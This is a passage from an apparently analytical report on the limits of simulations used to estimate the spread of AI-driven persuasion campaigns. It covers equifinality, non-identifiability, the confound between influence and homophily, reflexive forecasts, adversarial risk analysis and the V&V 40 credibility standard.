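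Saltelli and colleagues (2012) warn against understating the uncertainty of inputs to keep the output from becoming too vague to use. They quote the economist Edward Leamer, who accepts a conclusion only if the range of assumptions is wide enough to be credible and the resulting range of answers is narrow enough to be useful. The toy model fails this test because if m could be anything from 20 to 80, the threshold could be anything from 1.2% to 4%, which is too wide a range to settle whether even the human campaign is acceptable.

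A range can also be wrong without anyone intending to mislead. Engineers combined 286 smaller models into a safety model for a proposed radioactive waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. They assumed that water would seep through the rock at between 0.02 and 1 millimetre a year. Investigators later found a form of chlorine from atmospheric nuclear tests at the depth of the store, which meant that water had got there within decades. The revised rate was around 3 metres a year, thousands of times faster than the top of the range. Varying the rate within that range could not have exposed the mistake. Critics blamed the model's structure, which treated the rock as uniform when water was probably running through cracks.

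Some important assumptions never appear as inputs. A Dutch institute estimated that overhead power lines cause 0.4 to 0.5 extra cases of childhood leukaemia a year in the Netherlands. Reviewers later found 35 assumptions behind the figure, and those likely to affect it most tended to have the weakest support. The assumption they ranked first was that power lines cause leukaemia. Similarly, a spread estimate assumes that people who change their answer in a survey will go on to argue for their new view, and trying different values of m or p doesn't test that assumption.

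A more detailed simulation does not necessarily solve the problem. *Mind the hubris* (Puy and Saltelli, 2022) points out that each added mechanism brings new uncertain parameters, and that k parameters can interact in 2ᵏ − k − 1 ways. The toy model has three inputs and four possible interactions, while a model with ten inputs has 1,013. A model's output may therefore become more uncertain as the model becomes more realistic. Detailed models also take a lot of computing time, so modellers often can't explore that uncertainty, and the results look more precise than they are.

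Saltelli, Bammer and colleagues (2020), in *Five ways to ensure that models serve society*, recommend varying a model's mathematical relationships along with its inputs. In the toy model, an obvious relationship to vary is the use of a single p for every conversation. If p now describes only the AI, and q is the chance that a person persuades a friend, the total becomes

A = Ep/(1 − qm)

With q at 2% and m at 40, the campaign still persuades 100,000 people, so we couldn't tell from the total which version is right. But a 1% rise in the AI's persuasiveness now adds only 1% to the total, while a 1% rise in q adds about 4%. Compared with the original formula, this version moves most of the sensitivity from p, which experiments can at least partly measure, to q, which is a guess.

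The threshold for the AI model changes too. With a limit of 200,000 people, it rises from 2.2% to 4%. If m is 20, the threshold is 12%, three times what the original formula gives. If m is 50 or more, no level is safe, because each convert wins over at least one more person on average. Even a barely persuasive AI could then start a campaign that people spread by themselves.

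## Different models that fit the same data

A modeller can calibrate a simulation to records of past influence campaigns. This removes the need to guess m only if a single set of parameter values matches the records.

Often many different sets of parameter values fit the same data, a situation called equifinality. Beven (2005), in *A manifesto for the equifinality thesis*, explains that the word has a long history in the study of landforms, where quite different processes can produce similar landscapes. Beven applies it to models that predict a river's flow from rainfall. Modellers who try large numbers of parameter values in such a model commonly find good fits with values far from the best ones, and the best values can change with the data or the measure of fit. Beven blames this partly on modellers who add processes without collecting new data to determine the values of the parameters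 that come with them.

### Three fits to one campaign

Suppose investigators establish that a past campaign reached a million people directly and persuaded 100,000 in total. Each row of the table reproduces that total exactly. The last column gives the threshold for a limit of 200,000 people.

| p | m | R | Won over directly | Won over in total | Total if p rises by 10% | Threshold (p*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
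| 8% | 2.5 | 0.2 | 80,000 | 100,000 | 113,000 | 13.3% |
| 2% | 40 | 0.8 | 20,000 | 100,000 | 183,000 | 2.2% |
| 1% | 90 | 0.9 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,100,000 | 1.05% |

All three models fit the past data perfectly, but their forecasts for a slightly more persuasive AI differ by a factor of almost ten. (The highest forecast requires 100 million exposures, so a campaign in a smaller country could not reach it.) In the first row, the AI could become about 67% more persuasive before the campaign reached the limit, compared with about 11% in the second and 5% in the third.

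These are only three of infinitely many fits. With E at a million and A at 100,000, the formula for the total simplifies to

p = 1/(10 + m)

so every value of m has a p to match. If m is zero, p is 10% and nobody passes the message on at all.

### Data that cannot help and data that might

A model is structurally non-identifiable if even unlimited, error-free data of the kind available could not determine its parameter values. The toy model has this problem when the only data are totals. Under all three fits, a second campaign with the same message and an audience of two million would win over 200,000 people, so its total could not distinguish between them, and neither could totals from a hundred more campaigns. The modeller needs a different kind of data, such as the number of people won over directly.

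Practical non-identifiability means that the data could in principle distinguish between the models but are too scarce or too noisy to do so. Suppose researchers survey 400 of the people won over and ask whether they first heard the message from the campaign or from another person. If 20% say the campaign, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points, and the forecast for an AI that is 10% more persuasive lies between about 161,000 and 232,000 people. If 10% say the campaign, the margin is about 3 points, but the forecast starts at about 330,000 and has no upper limit, because R might pass 1. A larger survey would narrow both ranges, but it wouldn't correct errors caused by people misremembering where they first heard the message.

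Kao and Eisenberg (2018), in *Practical unidentifiability of a simple vector-borne disease model*, found both problems in a model of dengue, a disease spread by mosquitoes. Their original equations were structurally non-identifiable. A modeller could assume a larger population at risk, lower the share of cases that doctors report, adjust the transmission rate, and get exactly the same number of reported cases. Kao and Eisenberg solved this by merging some parameters, then fitted the remaining six to weekly cases from a 2010 outbreak in Kaohsiung, Taiwan. Very different parameter values fitted the data about equally well.

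To see whether this mattered, they took two sets of values that produced almost the same epidemic, with reproduction numbers of 1.30 and 1.33, and simulated removing 10% of the immature mosquitoes every day. The epidemic hardly shrank with one set and died out early with the other. A health department that calibrated the model to its own outbreak could therefore have reached either conclusion about the measure.

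The reproduction number (R) stayed nearly constant across the fits examined, so the data were informative about how fast dengue spread, but not about why. The equivalent for a persuasion campaign would be a weekly record of new converts. A modeller could estimate R from such a record if the rounds of sharing were distinct enough, but in real campaigns the rounds overlap.

### Influence or similarity

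The three fits share the same account of how the campaign works, but with real data even that may be uncertain. In *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, Shalizi and Thomas (2010) ask why Ian might jump off a bridge after his friend Joey does. Joey's example may have inspired him, which is social contagion. The cause may instead involve homophily, the tendency of similar people to associate. Ian and Joey may have become friends through a shared love of roller coasters, and the taste for thrills behind it may also make both likely to jump. A third possibility is that the bridge is collapsing, which would give both of them a reason to jump.

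The same ambiguity affects beliefs. Suppose Joey accepts a conspiracy theory in March and his friend Ian accepts it in April. Both distrust officials, but nobody has measured this trait. Distrust makes people more likely to accept the theory, so Joey's acceptance is evidence that he is distrustful. If distrustful people tend to befriend each other, it is also evidence that Ian is distrustful. Joey's behaviour in March therefore predicts Ian's in April even if they never discussed the theory. Shalizi and Thomas prove that observational data cannot, in general, distinguish influence between friends from the tendency to befriend similar people, however many people the researchers observe. Adjusting for Ian's earlier behaviour doesn't solve the problem, and neither does assuming all the relationships are linear.

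Some researchers had hoped to use one-sided friendships to distinguish influence from shared traits. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey doesn't name Ian, influence should run mainly from Joey to Ian, whereas a shared trait might affect both equally. Shalizi and Thomas tested this on 5,000 simulated networks of 400 people who had no influence on each other. The statistical test still favoured influence from the named friend in about 77% of the networks, when it should have done so in about half. The method failed because the people named as friends differed systematically from the people who named them.

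Social influence can also be mistaken for the effect of a personal trait. In another of their simulations, people chose between two options at random and then copied their friends, who tended to belong to the same social group. After a while, group membership predicted people's choices, although it had no effect on them. This particularly matters for language-model simulations, where an agent's opinions come partly from its persona. A modeller could build a pattern into the personas that came from people influencing each other in the real population.

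A cluster of converts among friends in the campaign that won over 100,000 people is therefore compatible with either a large m or an m of zero in an audience where receptive people know each other. In the second case, an AI that was 10% more persuasive would win over 110,000 people, and a safeguard against onward sharing would have no effect.

Researchers could separate influence from similarity if they measured every trait that affects both friendship and behaviour. One study that Shalizi and Thomas discuss matched users of a messaging service on 46 characteristics, but an unmeasured trait could still have accounted for some of the apparent influence. According to *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017), the available network data are highly unlikely to include enough traits. A less ambitious approach is to calculate the strongest link between friends'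 behaviour that similarity alone could produce, and attribute only the excess to influence. Shalizi and Thomas propose this as a topic for research but do not offer a general formula.

### Interaction or recall

The agents in language-model simulations may also be repeating what was in the model's training data. The dispute over this explanation began in 2025 with a study of the naming game, in which paired agents each pick a name from a list and score points if they pick the same one. The agents never see what the whole population is doing, but the population ends up agreeing on a single name.

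Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argued that the models might have learned from their training data how such games turn out. They described the game to 14 language models and asked what it reminded them of. Most identified it as a coordination game and said that the best move after a success was to repeat it. Many, though fewer, also predicted that the players would converge. The record of the game would look the same whether the agents were negotiating or reproducing published results.

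The original researchers responded in Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*. When they asked the models about the game, every model described it as a game between two players, not a population. If agents always repeated their first successful choice, different pairs would keep using different names, so a population can agree only if its agents adapt to each other. A small group of agents committed to a new name could also overturn an established one, which would be hard to explain if the agents were following a memorised script. The researchers accept that training data may be a more serious problem in other games, where the literature reports a typical human result.

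A later experiment supports part of each position. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026), 24 agents played the naming game with ten names. Six of the 12 language models reached agreement after 50 interactions, the earliest point the test could detect. In the five cases with detailed records, the agents matched in all of the first 20 interactions, always on the first name in the list. Bin Tareaf first interpreted this as recall, but all the agents had received the list in the same order. When each agent got its own shuffled list, the same five models took 75 to 129 interactions to agree. They still converged on the same name, so they shared a preference for it, but they now needed some negotiation to agree.

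Interaction can also produce results that the agents' individual preferences don't predict. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) studied populations of agents choosing between two words. When the words were "her" and "his", agents based on four different language models had nearly identical preferences on their own, but in groups, those based on two of the models settled on "her" and those based on the other two settled on "his".

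These agents do seem to influence each other. But estimating spread requires that they do so as people would, and the naming game gives little reason to expect this. In Bin Tareaf's experiment, even the slowest model reached agreement about twice as fast as a standard rule-based model of the game.

A language model's recall of past campaigns also weakens the case for calibrating to them. If the model has read about a famous campaign, the simulation may match its outcome without representing how it spread, and the match would not help predict how a new campaign would go. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), in a version updated in September 2026, reviews 576 simulation studies. Six recent language models correctly identified the purpose of the simulation from its instructions in 65.2% of cases. The figure was 50.8% in an earlier pilot with older models and fewer studies, so the problem may be growing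 as models improve.

Agents' instructions can also build in the result. One study of fake news told its agents to favour information that agreed with their existing beliefs, because people do. *The PIMMUR Principles* reports that deleting that instruction reduced the share of agents who believed the fake news from 56% to 33%. A modeller trying to match a real figure could have done so by adjusting the instruction instead of m.

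### What calibration methods can do

*Pattern-oriented modeling of agent-based complex systems* (Grimm, Revilla and colleagues, 2005) recommends a strategy from ecology in which modellers compare a simulation with several observed patterns at once and reject versions that fail to reproduce them. This works only if the competing versions differ on the patterns chosen. In the toy model, the total and the size of the second round would be a poor choice, because the second round is 16,000 people both when p is 8% and m is 2.5 and when p is 2% and m is 40. The size of the first round would distinguish these fits, since it is 80,000 people in the first and 20,000 in the second. For IO Factory, whose campaigns produced near-equal shifts by different routes, the share of exposures that changed a score would be a more useful second pattern than another final average.

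Comparing a model's later behavior with people's can reveal flaws even if the model starts out realistically. Bin Tareaf also had agents contribute money to a common pool over ten rounds. In the first round, eight of 11 language models matched the average human contribution. By the last round, none did, because people gradually give less and most of the models did not.

Profile likelihood can show whether the data determine a parameter. The modeller fixes the parameter at one value, adjusts all the others to get the best possible fit, and repeats this for a range of values to plot a curve of the best fits. The data confine the parameter to a finite range only if the fit gets clearly worse on both sides of the best value. With only the campaign's total to match, the curve for m is perfectly flat, because p = 1/(10 + m) gives an exact fit for every value of m. Kao and Eisenberg obtained nearly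 flat curves for all six of their dengue parameters, and adding simulated mosquito counts, with daily readings and no errors, made little difference. The method can reveal the problem and help researchers decide what to measure next, but it doesn't solve it.

Approximate Bayesian computation gives probabilities for the parameter values. The modeler first states how likely each value seemed before seeing the data. The computer draws many sets of values from those starting probabilities, runs the simulation with each, and keeps the sets whose output comes close to the observations. The method suits simulations that are too complicated for ordinary statistical formulas. But if an m of 40 and an m of 90 fit the data equally well, the final probabilities will depend heavily on the starting ones. A modeler who assumed at the start that m was probably near 40 would get an answer near 40, and might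 wrongly think the data supported it.

History matching is more modest, because it only rules values out. *Uncertainty Quantification for Agent Based Models* (2024) starts from the equation

z = f(x) + d + e

where z is the observation, f(x) is the model's output for the parameter values x, d is the error that comes from the model being a simplification, and e is the measurement error. The modeller discards values whose output is too far from the observation for d and e to explain, then samples more closely from what is left and repeats the process. Suppose that the observed total is 100,000, the two errors together have a standard deviation of 10,000, and the modeller discards anything more than three standard deviations away. An m of 20 with a p of 2% gives 33,000 people and is ruled out. All three fits in the table remain. If researchers then find that the campaign won over 20,000 people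 directly, with a standard deviation of 2,000, only the fit with an m of 40 survives out of the three.

Sometimes no values survive, which shows that the model itself is wrong. A search for the best fit would return an answer even then. However, the modeller has to judge how large d should be, and may discard the correct values by making it too small.

History matching can also be more efficient than approximate Bayesian computation. *Bayesian uncertainty analysis for complex systems biology models* (Vernon et al., 2016) describes a test on an epidemic model with 22 parameters, in which a powerful version of approximate Bayesian computation found no match to the data. History matching found many matches with about half as many runs. This efficiency is useful for language-model simulations, where a single run can take hours. History matching produces a set of models that have not been ruled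 out, and a regulator could look for a decision that is acceptable under all of them.

### Measuring m directly

Kao and Eisenberg had more success when they assumed that some of the dengue parameters had been measured independently, but they had to fix at least four of the six before the data could determine the rest. In the toy model, fixing either p or m is enough to determine the other. Researchers already measure persuasive effects in laboratories, but the experts' adjustments for inattention would leave anywhere from 1% to 60% of the measured effect, so a 13-point effect could mean a p of anywhere from 0.13% to 7.8%. That range includes two of the three fits and nearly reaches the third, so m is the better parameter to measure.

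In the last two fits, each convert wins over an average of 0.8 or 0.9 other people, but the number of listeners is 40 in one and 90 in the other. Researchers could tell these fits apart by asking people whom an AI had just won over to keep a diary of everyone with whom they raised the argument. They wouldn't need to establish whether those listeners changed their minds, which would be a much harder way to separate the fits.

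Suppose 100 people keep the diary and report an average of 40 listeners, with a standard deviation of 40 because some people talk far more than others. The 95% confidence interval for m is about 32 to 48, which rules out both 2.5 and 90. The forecast for an AI that is 10% more persuasive narrows from 113,000–1.1 million people to 162,000–212,000, but this range still includes the limit of 200,000. With the same average and standard deviation, it would take about 250 diaries to bring the top of the range down to the limit.

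A diary doesn't show whether the listeners would have accepted the claim anyway. To separate influence from similarity, researchers could choose at random who talks to the AI, then compare the friends of those who did with the friends of those who did not. Random assignment would make the two groups of friends similar on average, so a difference larger than chance would be evidence of influence. Researchers could also repeat the campaign with a weaker message, which would be no more dangerous than the original. If the message were 10% less persuasive, the three fits would predict 88,000, 64,000 and 47,000 people.

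Even if researchers knew m exactly, they would not know whether a more persuasive AI also makes the people who repeat its argument more persuasive. With m at 40 in both cases, a 10% more persuasive AI wins over 183,000 people if it does and 110,000 if it doesn't. Researchers could test this by having some participants talk to a more persuasive AI and others to a less persuasive one, asking those who were won over to try to persuade a friend, and comparing how many friends each group persuades.

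## Predictions that change the behaviour they predict

Even an exact measurement of m would describe only how people behave today. If a developer or regulator publishes a forecast based on it, platforms, journalists and campaigners may react in ways that change m. Social scientists call this effect reflexivity.

*The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) illustrates how a prediction can make itself come true with an imaginary bank in 1932. The bank is sound, but a rumour that it is about to fail leads depositors to rush to withdraw their money, which causes it to fail. Astronomers don't have this problem, because a comet returns on the same date whatever they predict. Merton also mentions the opposite case, a prophecy that causes people to prevent what it predicts.

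A self-fulfilling prophecy is hard to expose because events seem to confirm it. Merton's main example was American trade unions that excluded Black workers because union members saw them as strikebreakers. The excluded workers had few other jobs open to them, so many did replace strikers. Strikebreaking by Black workers almost disappeared in industries where unions began to admit them, which suggests that the exclusion had caused it.

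Publishing a forecast of a manipulation campaign could make the forecast wrong. Suppose that platforms reduce m by 1 for every 10,000 people the published forecast says will be won over. The toy model forecasts 100,000, so m falls from 40 to 30, R falls from 0.8 to 0.6, and the campaign wins over 50,000 people. An auditor who compared the two totals would find that the forecast was twice the actual total, although the simulator was right about what would have happened without the forecast. Under the European code of practice, that apparent error could then count towards the safety margin for the simulator's next estimate.

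People can also change their behaviour without hearing any forecast. In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas criticised economists for fitting models to data from a period with one policy and using them to predict the effects of another. People's behaviour depends partly on what they expect under the old policy, so the model's parameters may change when the policy does. For instance, a government might notice that unemployment was low in years of high inflation and raise inflation to reduce unemployment. Once workers and firms expect the higher inflation, they allow for it in wages and prices, and the old relationship may disappear. Similarly, a model calibrated to past campaigns may depend on people's assumption that a human wrote the arguments they read, and people may stop assuming this once a very persuasive AI is released.

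### A forecast that allows for its own effect

Reflexivity does not make correct public forecasts impossible. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed this in 1954, and Herbert Simon did so in the same year for election polls. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, summarises both arguments. Let F be the published forecast and g(F) the outcome after people have reacted to it. The forecast is correct if

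g(F) = F

Such a forecast exists if g is continuous and bounded. The number of people persuaded must lie between zero and the whole population, so a forecast of zero can't be too high and a forecast of the whole population can't be too low. If the outcome never jumps as the forecast rises, some forecast in that range must be exactly right.

With the platforms' reaction included, the toy model becomes

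g(F) = 20,000/(0.2 + F/500,000)

Setting this equal to F gives F² + 100,000F − 10,000,000,000 = 0, whose positive solution is about 61,800. If the forecaster publishes that number, platforms reduce m to about 33.8, and the campaign wins over about 61,800 people.

To find this number, the forecaster has to know E, p, the original m and how the platforms will react, including how far they believe the forecast. If the platforms are only half convinced, and reduce m by 1 for every 20,000 people in the forecast, about 76,400 people are won over when the published forecast is 61,800. The correct forecast would have been 73,200. Palacio-Vera calls these requirements stringent, and points out that forecasters might never discover the correct forecast even if it exists.

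On the other hand, the reaction makes the forecast less sensitive to m. Raising m from 40 to 45 doubles the total from 100,000 to 200,000 if there is no reaction, but raises the correct forecast only from 61,800 to about 78,100 if there is one. The forecaster can therefore tolerate a larger error in m, but has to estimate how strong the reaction is, which nobody has measured either.

More than one forecast can also be correct. Suppose news coverage of the forecast gets people talking about the campaign, so that m rises by 1 for every 50,000 people in the forecast. Forecasts of about 138,000 and 362,000 would then both prove correct if published. With a limit of 200,000, the campaign would be acceptable only under the lower forecast, and checking the published forecast against the outcome would not reveal that another was possible.

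Palacio-Vera distinguishes "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, from "hermits", who do the opposite. Depositors in a bank run are trackers, while drivers who avoid a road they expect to be busy are hermits. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a public forecast can be correct even when a correct private one is impossible. With enough hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is. This holds even if the forecaster doesn't know how many people believe the forecast, because people revise their expectations after each error. People who adopt a view because it seems popular behave like trackers, which makes a persuasion campaign one of the harder cases for public forecasting.

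Real outcomes are also partly random, so a forecaster can at best be right on average. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that even this may be impossible in an otherwise well-behaved economy unless the forecast uses only a very narrow class of data.

Risk thresholds create a further problem because they are meant to cause an abrupt reaction. Suppose that m is 46, so the campaign would win over 250,000 people, and that any forecast of 200,000 or more triggers a safeguard that halves m. No forecast can then be correct, because the campaign wins over only about 37,000 people if the forecast triggers the safeguard and 250,000 if it doesn't.

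The regulator can avoid this by asking for one forecast with the safeguard and one without, and comparing the second to the limit. This accounts for the regulator's own reaction to the forecast, but the forecaster must still allow for everyone else's.

### Stable and optimal predictions

A forecaster who doesn't know the reaction could try to learn it by updating the forecast after each campaign. Suppose the toy forecaster first publishes 100,000, then uses each outcome as the forecast for the next identical campaign. The outcomes are 50,000, 66,700, 60,000, 62,500 and 61,500. Each error is less than half the size of the one before, and the forecast settles at 61,800.

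*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) analyses this procedure for machine learning models. In one example, a bank charges risky borrowers more interest, which makes them more likely to default. A model is performatively stable if it is the best possible model for the data that result from using it, so retraining it on those data would leave it unchanged. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest average loss when each model is judged on the data that result from its own use. The loss is whatever the forecaster wants to minimise, such as the squared error.

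They show the difference between stable and optimal predictions with a coin whose bias depends on the prediction. As an illustration, suppose the coin's chance of landing heads is 70%, plus a fifth of the amount by which the published prediction exceeds 50%. A prediction of 75% is stable, because it makes the true chance exactly 75%. The optimal prediction, which has the lowest average squared error, is about 83%, although it raises the true chance to only about 77%. That error is 0.183, compared with 0.188 for the stable prediction. The higher prediction does better because it makes the coin more predictable, which outweighs the error from overstating the chance.

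The gap can be much larger. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) warn in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable models can be far from optimal, and they develop methods for finding the optimum directly. In the toy model, if the loss is the number of people won over, the optimal forecast is 400,000 or more, because platforms would then reduce m to zero and the campaign would win over only the 20,000 people it persuaded directly. The forecast would be too high by a factor of at least 20, and platforms would probably not believe the next one. A regulator should therefore know whether a forecaster is trying to be accurate or to provoke a response.

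Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model, the most that the distribution of outcomes can shift per unit change in the model's parameters. γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the parameters or the data change. Each retraining reduces the distance to the stable model to at most εβ/γ times its previous value. If ε is too large, retraining may never converge.

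For a single forecast scored by its squared error, γ and β are equal, so the outcome must change by less than one person for each person added to the forecast. The toy model meets this condition. Between forecasts of 50,000 and 100,000, raising the forecast by 1,000 people reduces the outcome by 250 to 440. The safeguard triggered at 200,000 does not, and retraining would alternate between 250,000 and 37,000 forever.

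Retraining is a poor way to learn where to set a threshold for severe harm, because it requires several real campaigns. Perdomo and colleagues also assume that the same model always produces the same distribution of data, but platforms that have seen earlier forecasts fail may react differently to the next one.

### The dispute over terrorism risk

Perdomo and colleagues also cover loan applicants who change their finances to get a better score from a bank's model. The people behind a manipulation campaign can similarly study a risk assessment and change their plans. Terrorism analysts have argued for years about whether ordinary risk assessment works against opponents who adapt in this way.

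In 2006, the US Department of Homeland Security assessed the risk that terrorists would release any of 28 biological agents. It used probabilistic risk assessment, a method engineers developed for systems such as nuclear reactors. Experts estimated the probability of each step in an attack, and the program treated the terrorists' decisions as random events. A National Research Council committee reviewed the assessment and in 2008 advised the department not to use it. The committee found mathematical errors, but its more basic objection was that terrorists observe defences and look for weaknesses, so the probability that they choose a particular attack "should be an output of analysis, not an input".

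The engineer's approach often defines risk as threat (the probability of an attack) times vulnerability (the probability that it succeeds) times consequence. Anterola and colleagues' estimate for cyberattacks has a similar structure. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, objects that the formula ignores correlations between the three terms. For example, if attackers wait for days when the defences are weak, multiplying the average threat by the average vulnerability underestimates the risk. Cox recommends modelling how attackers pursue their goals instead of asking experts to guess what attackers will do.

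Barry Ezell and colleagues defended probabilistic risk assessment in 2010. They considered expected consequences a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk. In their view, every probability, whether of a terrorist attack or an earthquake, depends on what the analyst currently knows.

*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives examples in which an attacker's response to a prediction determines whether it is correct. Suppose experts rank five attacks by likelihood and the attacker sees the ranking. The attacker avoids the top two, because the defender may be ready for them, and the bottom two, because they probably wouldn't work. That leaves the middle one, so any ranking the experts produce will be wrong. If the attacker instead trusts the experts and chooses whichever attack they rank first, even a random ranking will predict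 the attack correctly. A developer who published a ranking of manipulation scenarios could have either problem.

Keeping the assessment secret doesn't fully solve this, because attackers do their own research. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can reduce the deaths from one attack to 100,000, or the deaths from each to 200,000. On a simple analysis, the attacker will choose B, so the defender should defend against B alone. But suppose the attacker can first find out whether B would work, and will switch to A if it wouldn't. Defending against B alone then saves 540,000 lives on average, while defending against both saves 576,000.

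Ezell and a co-author replied in a letter that intelligence analysts obviously consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't show that the proposed alternatives would work at full scale. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox (2011) answered that analysts cannot account for information they don't have, and that one counterexample disproves a general claim.

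They also criticised Ezell for citing, as evidence of high standards, a government system for predicting political crises that aimed for 80% accuracy. An evaluation of the system had found that a naive model that predicted no change could nearly reach that target while missing every new outbreak of conflict. An influence simulator tested mostly in quiet periods could score well in the same way.

Ezell and colleagues are right that a defender can always use the available information to assign a probability to an attack. Brown and Cox show that this probability can lead to the wrong defence, but their examples are invented, so they can't show how often that happens. A defender with a limited budget still needs some way to set priorities.

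### Games between a campaign and a platform

*Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, a chapter of a National Research Council committee's report, describes three alternative models. One is a decision tree in which terrorists choose the option with the highest expected damage. Another has three stages: the defender invests, the attacker observes the investments and chooses the most damaging attack, and the defender then limits the damage with the resources already in place. The third is a game-theoretic model that also represents randomness in the consequences.

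A similar calculation is possible for the toy campaign. Suppose its operator can reach a million people through either public posts, where m is 40, or private groups, where m is 35. The platform can reduce m either by 20 on public posts or by 10 in both places. The table gives the number of people won over.

| Platform's choice | Through public posts | Through private groups | Operator's best option |
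|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 100,000 | 66,700 | 100,000 |
| Reduce m by 20 on public posts | 33,300 | 66,700 | 66,700 |
| Reduce m by 10 in both places | 50,000 | 40,000 | 50,000 |

If a simulation assumes that the operator will keep using public posts, the best defence in the simulation will be to concentrate on those posts, and it will predict that the operator persuades 33,300 people. An operator who sees this defence will move to private groups and persuade twice as many. The platform should therefore divide its defence between public posts and private groups.

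That recommendation assumes that the operator observes the defence, knows roughly what each channel would yield, and wants to win over as many people as possible. The committee justified similar assumptions with evidence that al-Qaeda wanted to maximise the damage the United States wanted to minimise. It added that the defender does better than the model predicts if the attacker wants something else. But an operator who is paid by the post, or wants only to reach one small group, may not behave as the model predicts, and a defence designed for the worst case may be wasteful.

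Standard game theory often assumes that the players share common knowledge of the game. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (2020) criticises this assumption as often unrealistic, and notes that experiments in behavioural economics have repeatedly found people departing from the theory's predictions. Adversarial risk analysis relaxes the assumption. *Insider threat modeling* (2019) explains that it looks for the best decision for one player, usually the defender, rather than an equilibrium for all players.

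In the example, the platform would estimate the probability that the operator switches to private groups. Dividing the defence gives the lower expected total if that probability is above 50%, and concentrating on public posts does if it is below. The platform only needs to decide whether the probability is above or below 50%, but that still requires judging an operator whose information and aims it may not know.

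### Whether simulated harm is too high or too low

Most influence simulations leave out at least some of these reactions. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used language models to simulate 200 people, based on the recorded views of Reddit users. It added 80 AI agents that argued against the majority for 50 rounds. The share of simulated people opposed to capitalism ended up 33 percentage points higher than without the AI agents, while the share opposed to feminism ended up only half a point higher. The simulation had no moderators to remove the AI agents and no opposing campaign.

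Leaving defenders out of a simulation makes its estimate too high if they would have reacted in time. Google DeepMind relies on such social defences when it sets its security level for manipulation. Results from He and colleagues suggest that the speed of the reaction matters. In a simulated discussion of abortion, opposition ended about 1 point above the baseline if the AI agents left after 10 rounds, but 5.5 points above it if they left after 30, because the simulated people continued to influence each other. These simulated people are language models, so the number of rounds doesn't show how many days a real platform would have to react.

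An estimate will be too low if it ignores how the campaign itself adapts. He and colleagues found no detectable effect with 5 or 20 AI agents, but a clear one with 80. In a separate test with 50 simulated people, a single AI agent raised opposition from 10% to 43% when everyone could see its posts. A real operator could try many settings and keep the most effective, so an estimate for a typical campaign may be well below what a determined operator would achieve.

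An operator can also plan a campaign around a published threshold. Suppose a regulator applies the toy model's threshold of 2.2%, which assumes an audience of a million, and a company releases a model that passes with a p of 2.1% and has no safeguards. With an audience of a million, a campaign using it would win over about 131,000 people. But if the operator buys enough advertising to reach 1.52 million people, the total reaches the limit of 200,000.

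Defences can make matters worse if they push attackers towards something more effective. Brown and Cox give an invented record of two kinds of attack:

| Attackers | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B works better than A for both kinds of attacker, but its overall success rate is lower because ordinary attackers made nearly all the attempts with it. A defender who sees only the totals would therefore strengthen the defences against A. If the new defences lead everyone to switch to B, the success rate nearly doubles for elite attackers and doubles for ordinary ones. Similarly, if safeguards on one company's AI model drive skilled operators to a channel that only amateurs have used so far, the record of past campaigns will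 understate the danger from that channel.

A low forecast can also weaken the defence. If the platforms in the toy model react as originally assumed, they respond to a published forecast of 20,000 by reducing m by only 2, and the campaign wins over about 83,000 people.

A simulation that leaves out both kinds of adaptation can therefore overestimate or underestimate the risk, depending on whether defenders or operators adapt faster. A developer can't treat its estimate as a safe upper limit on the grounds that society will adapt.

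## Credibility standards for simulations in engineering and medicine

Engineers and medical regulators also use simulations that may be wrong by an unknown amount, sometimes when lives are at stake. They have written standards for deciding how much evidence a simulation needs before it can support a safety decision.

### How V&V 40 works

The standard for simulations of medical devices is *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation* (2018), known as V&V 40, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). The 2018 edition is still current. V&V 40's central rule is that a model needs more evidence the more a decision relies on it and the worse the consequences of a wrong decision would be.

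The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) follows the same approach in its guidance for manufacturers, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023). Pathmanathan (2024), in an FDA presentation of the same title, illustrates the procedure with a device that might crack after repeated loading. The main steps are:

1. State the question of interest. It must be about the real world and narrow enough to answer. "Is the device safe?" is too broad, but engineers can answer whether the device will resist cracking under the worst loads they expect.
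2. Define the context of use, which is the model's role and scope in answering that question. In the example, the engineers combine the simulation's predictions with physical fatigue tests.
3. Rate the model's influence, which is its weight compared with the other evidence. Without the physical tests, the influence would be higher.
4. Rate the consequence of a wrong decision, which ranges from inconvenience for a patient to serious injury or death.
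5. Combine the two ratings into the model risk, the possibility that the model leads to a wrong decision and so to harm.
6. Set credibility goals that match the model risk.

The goals cover verification, validation and applicability. Verification checks whether the program solves its equations correctly, and validation checks whether the results match the real world. Applicability is about whether the validation is relevant to the question. For example, tests of a device in air may not show how it would behave inside an artery.

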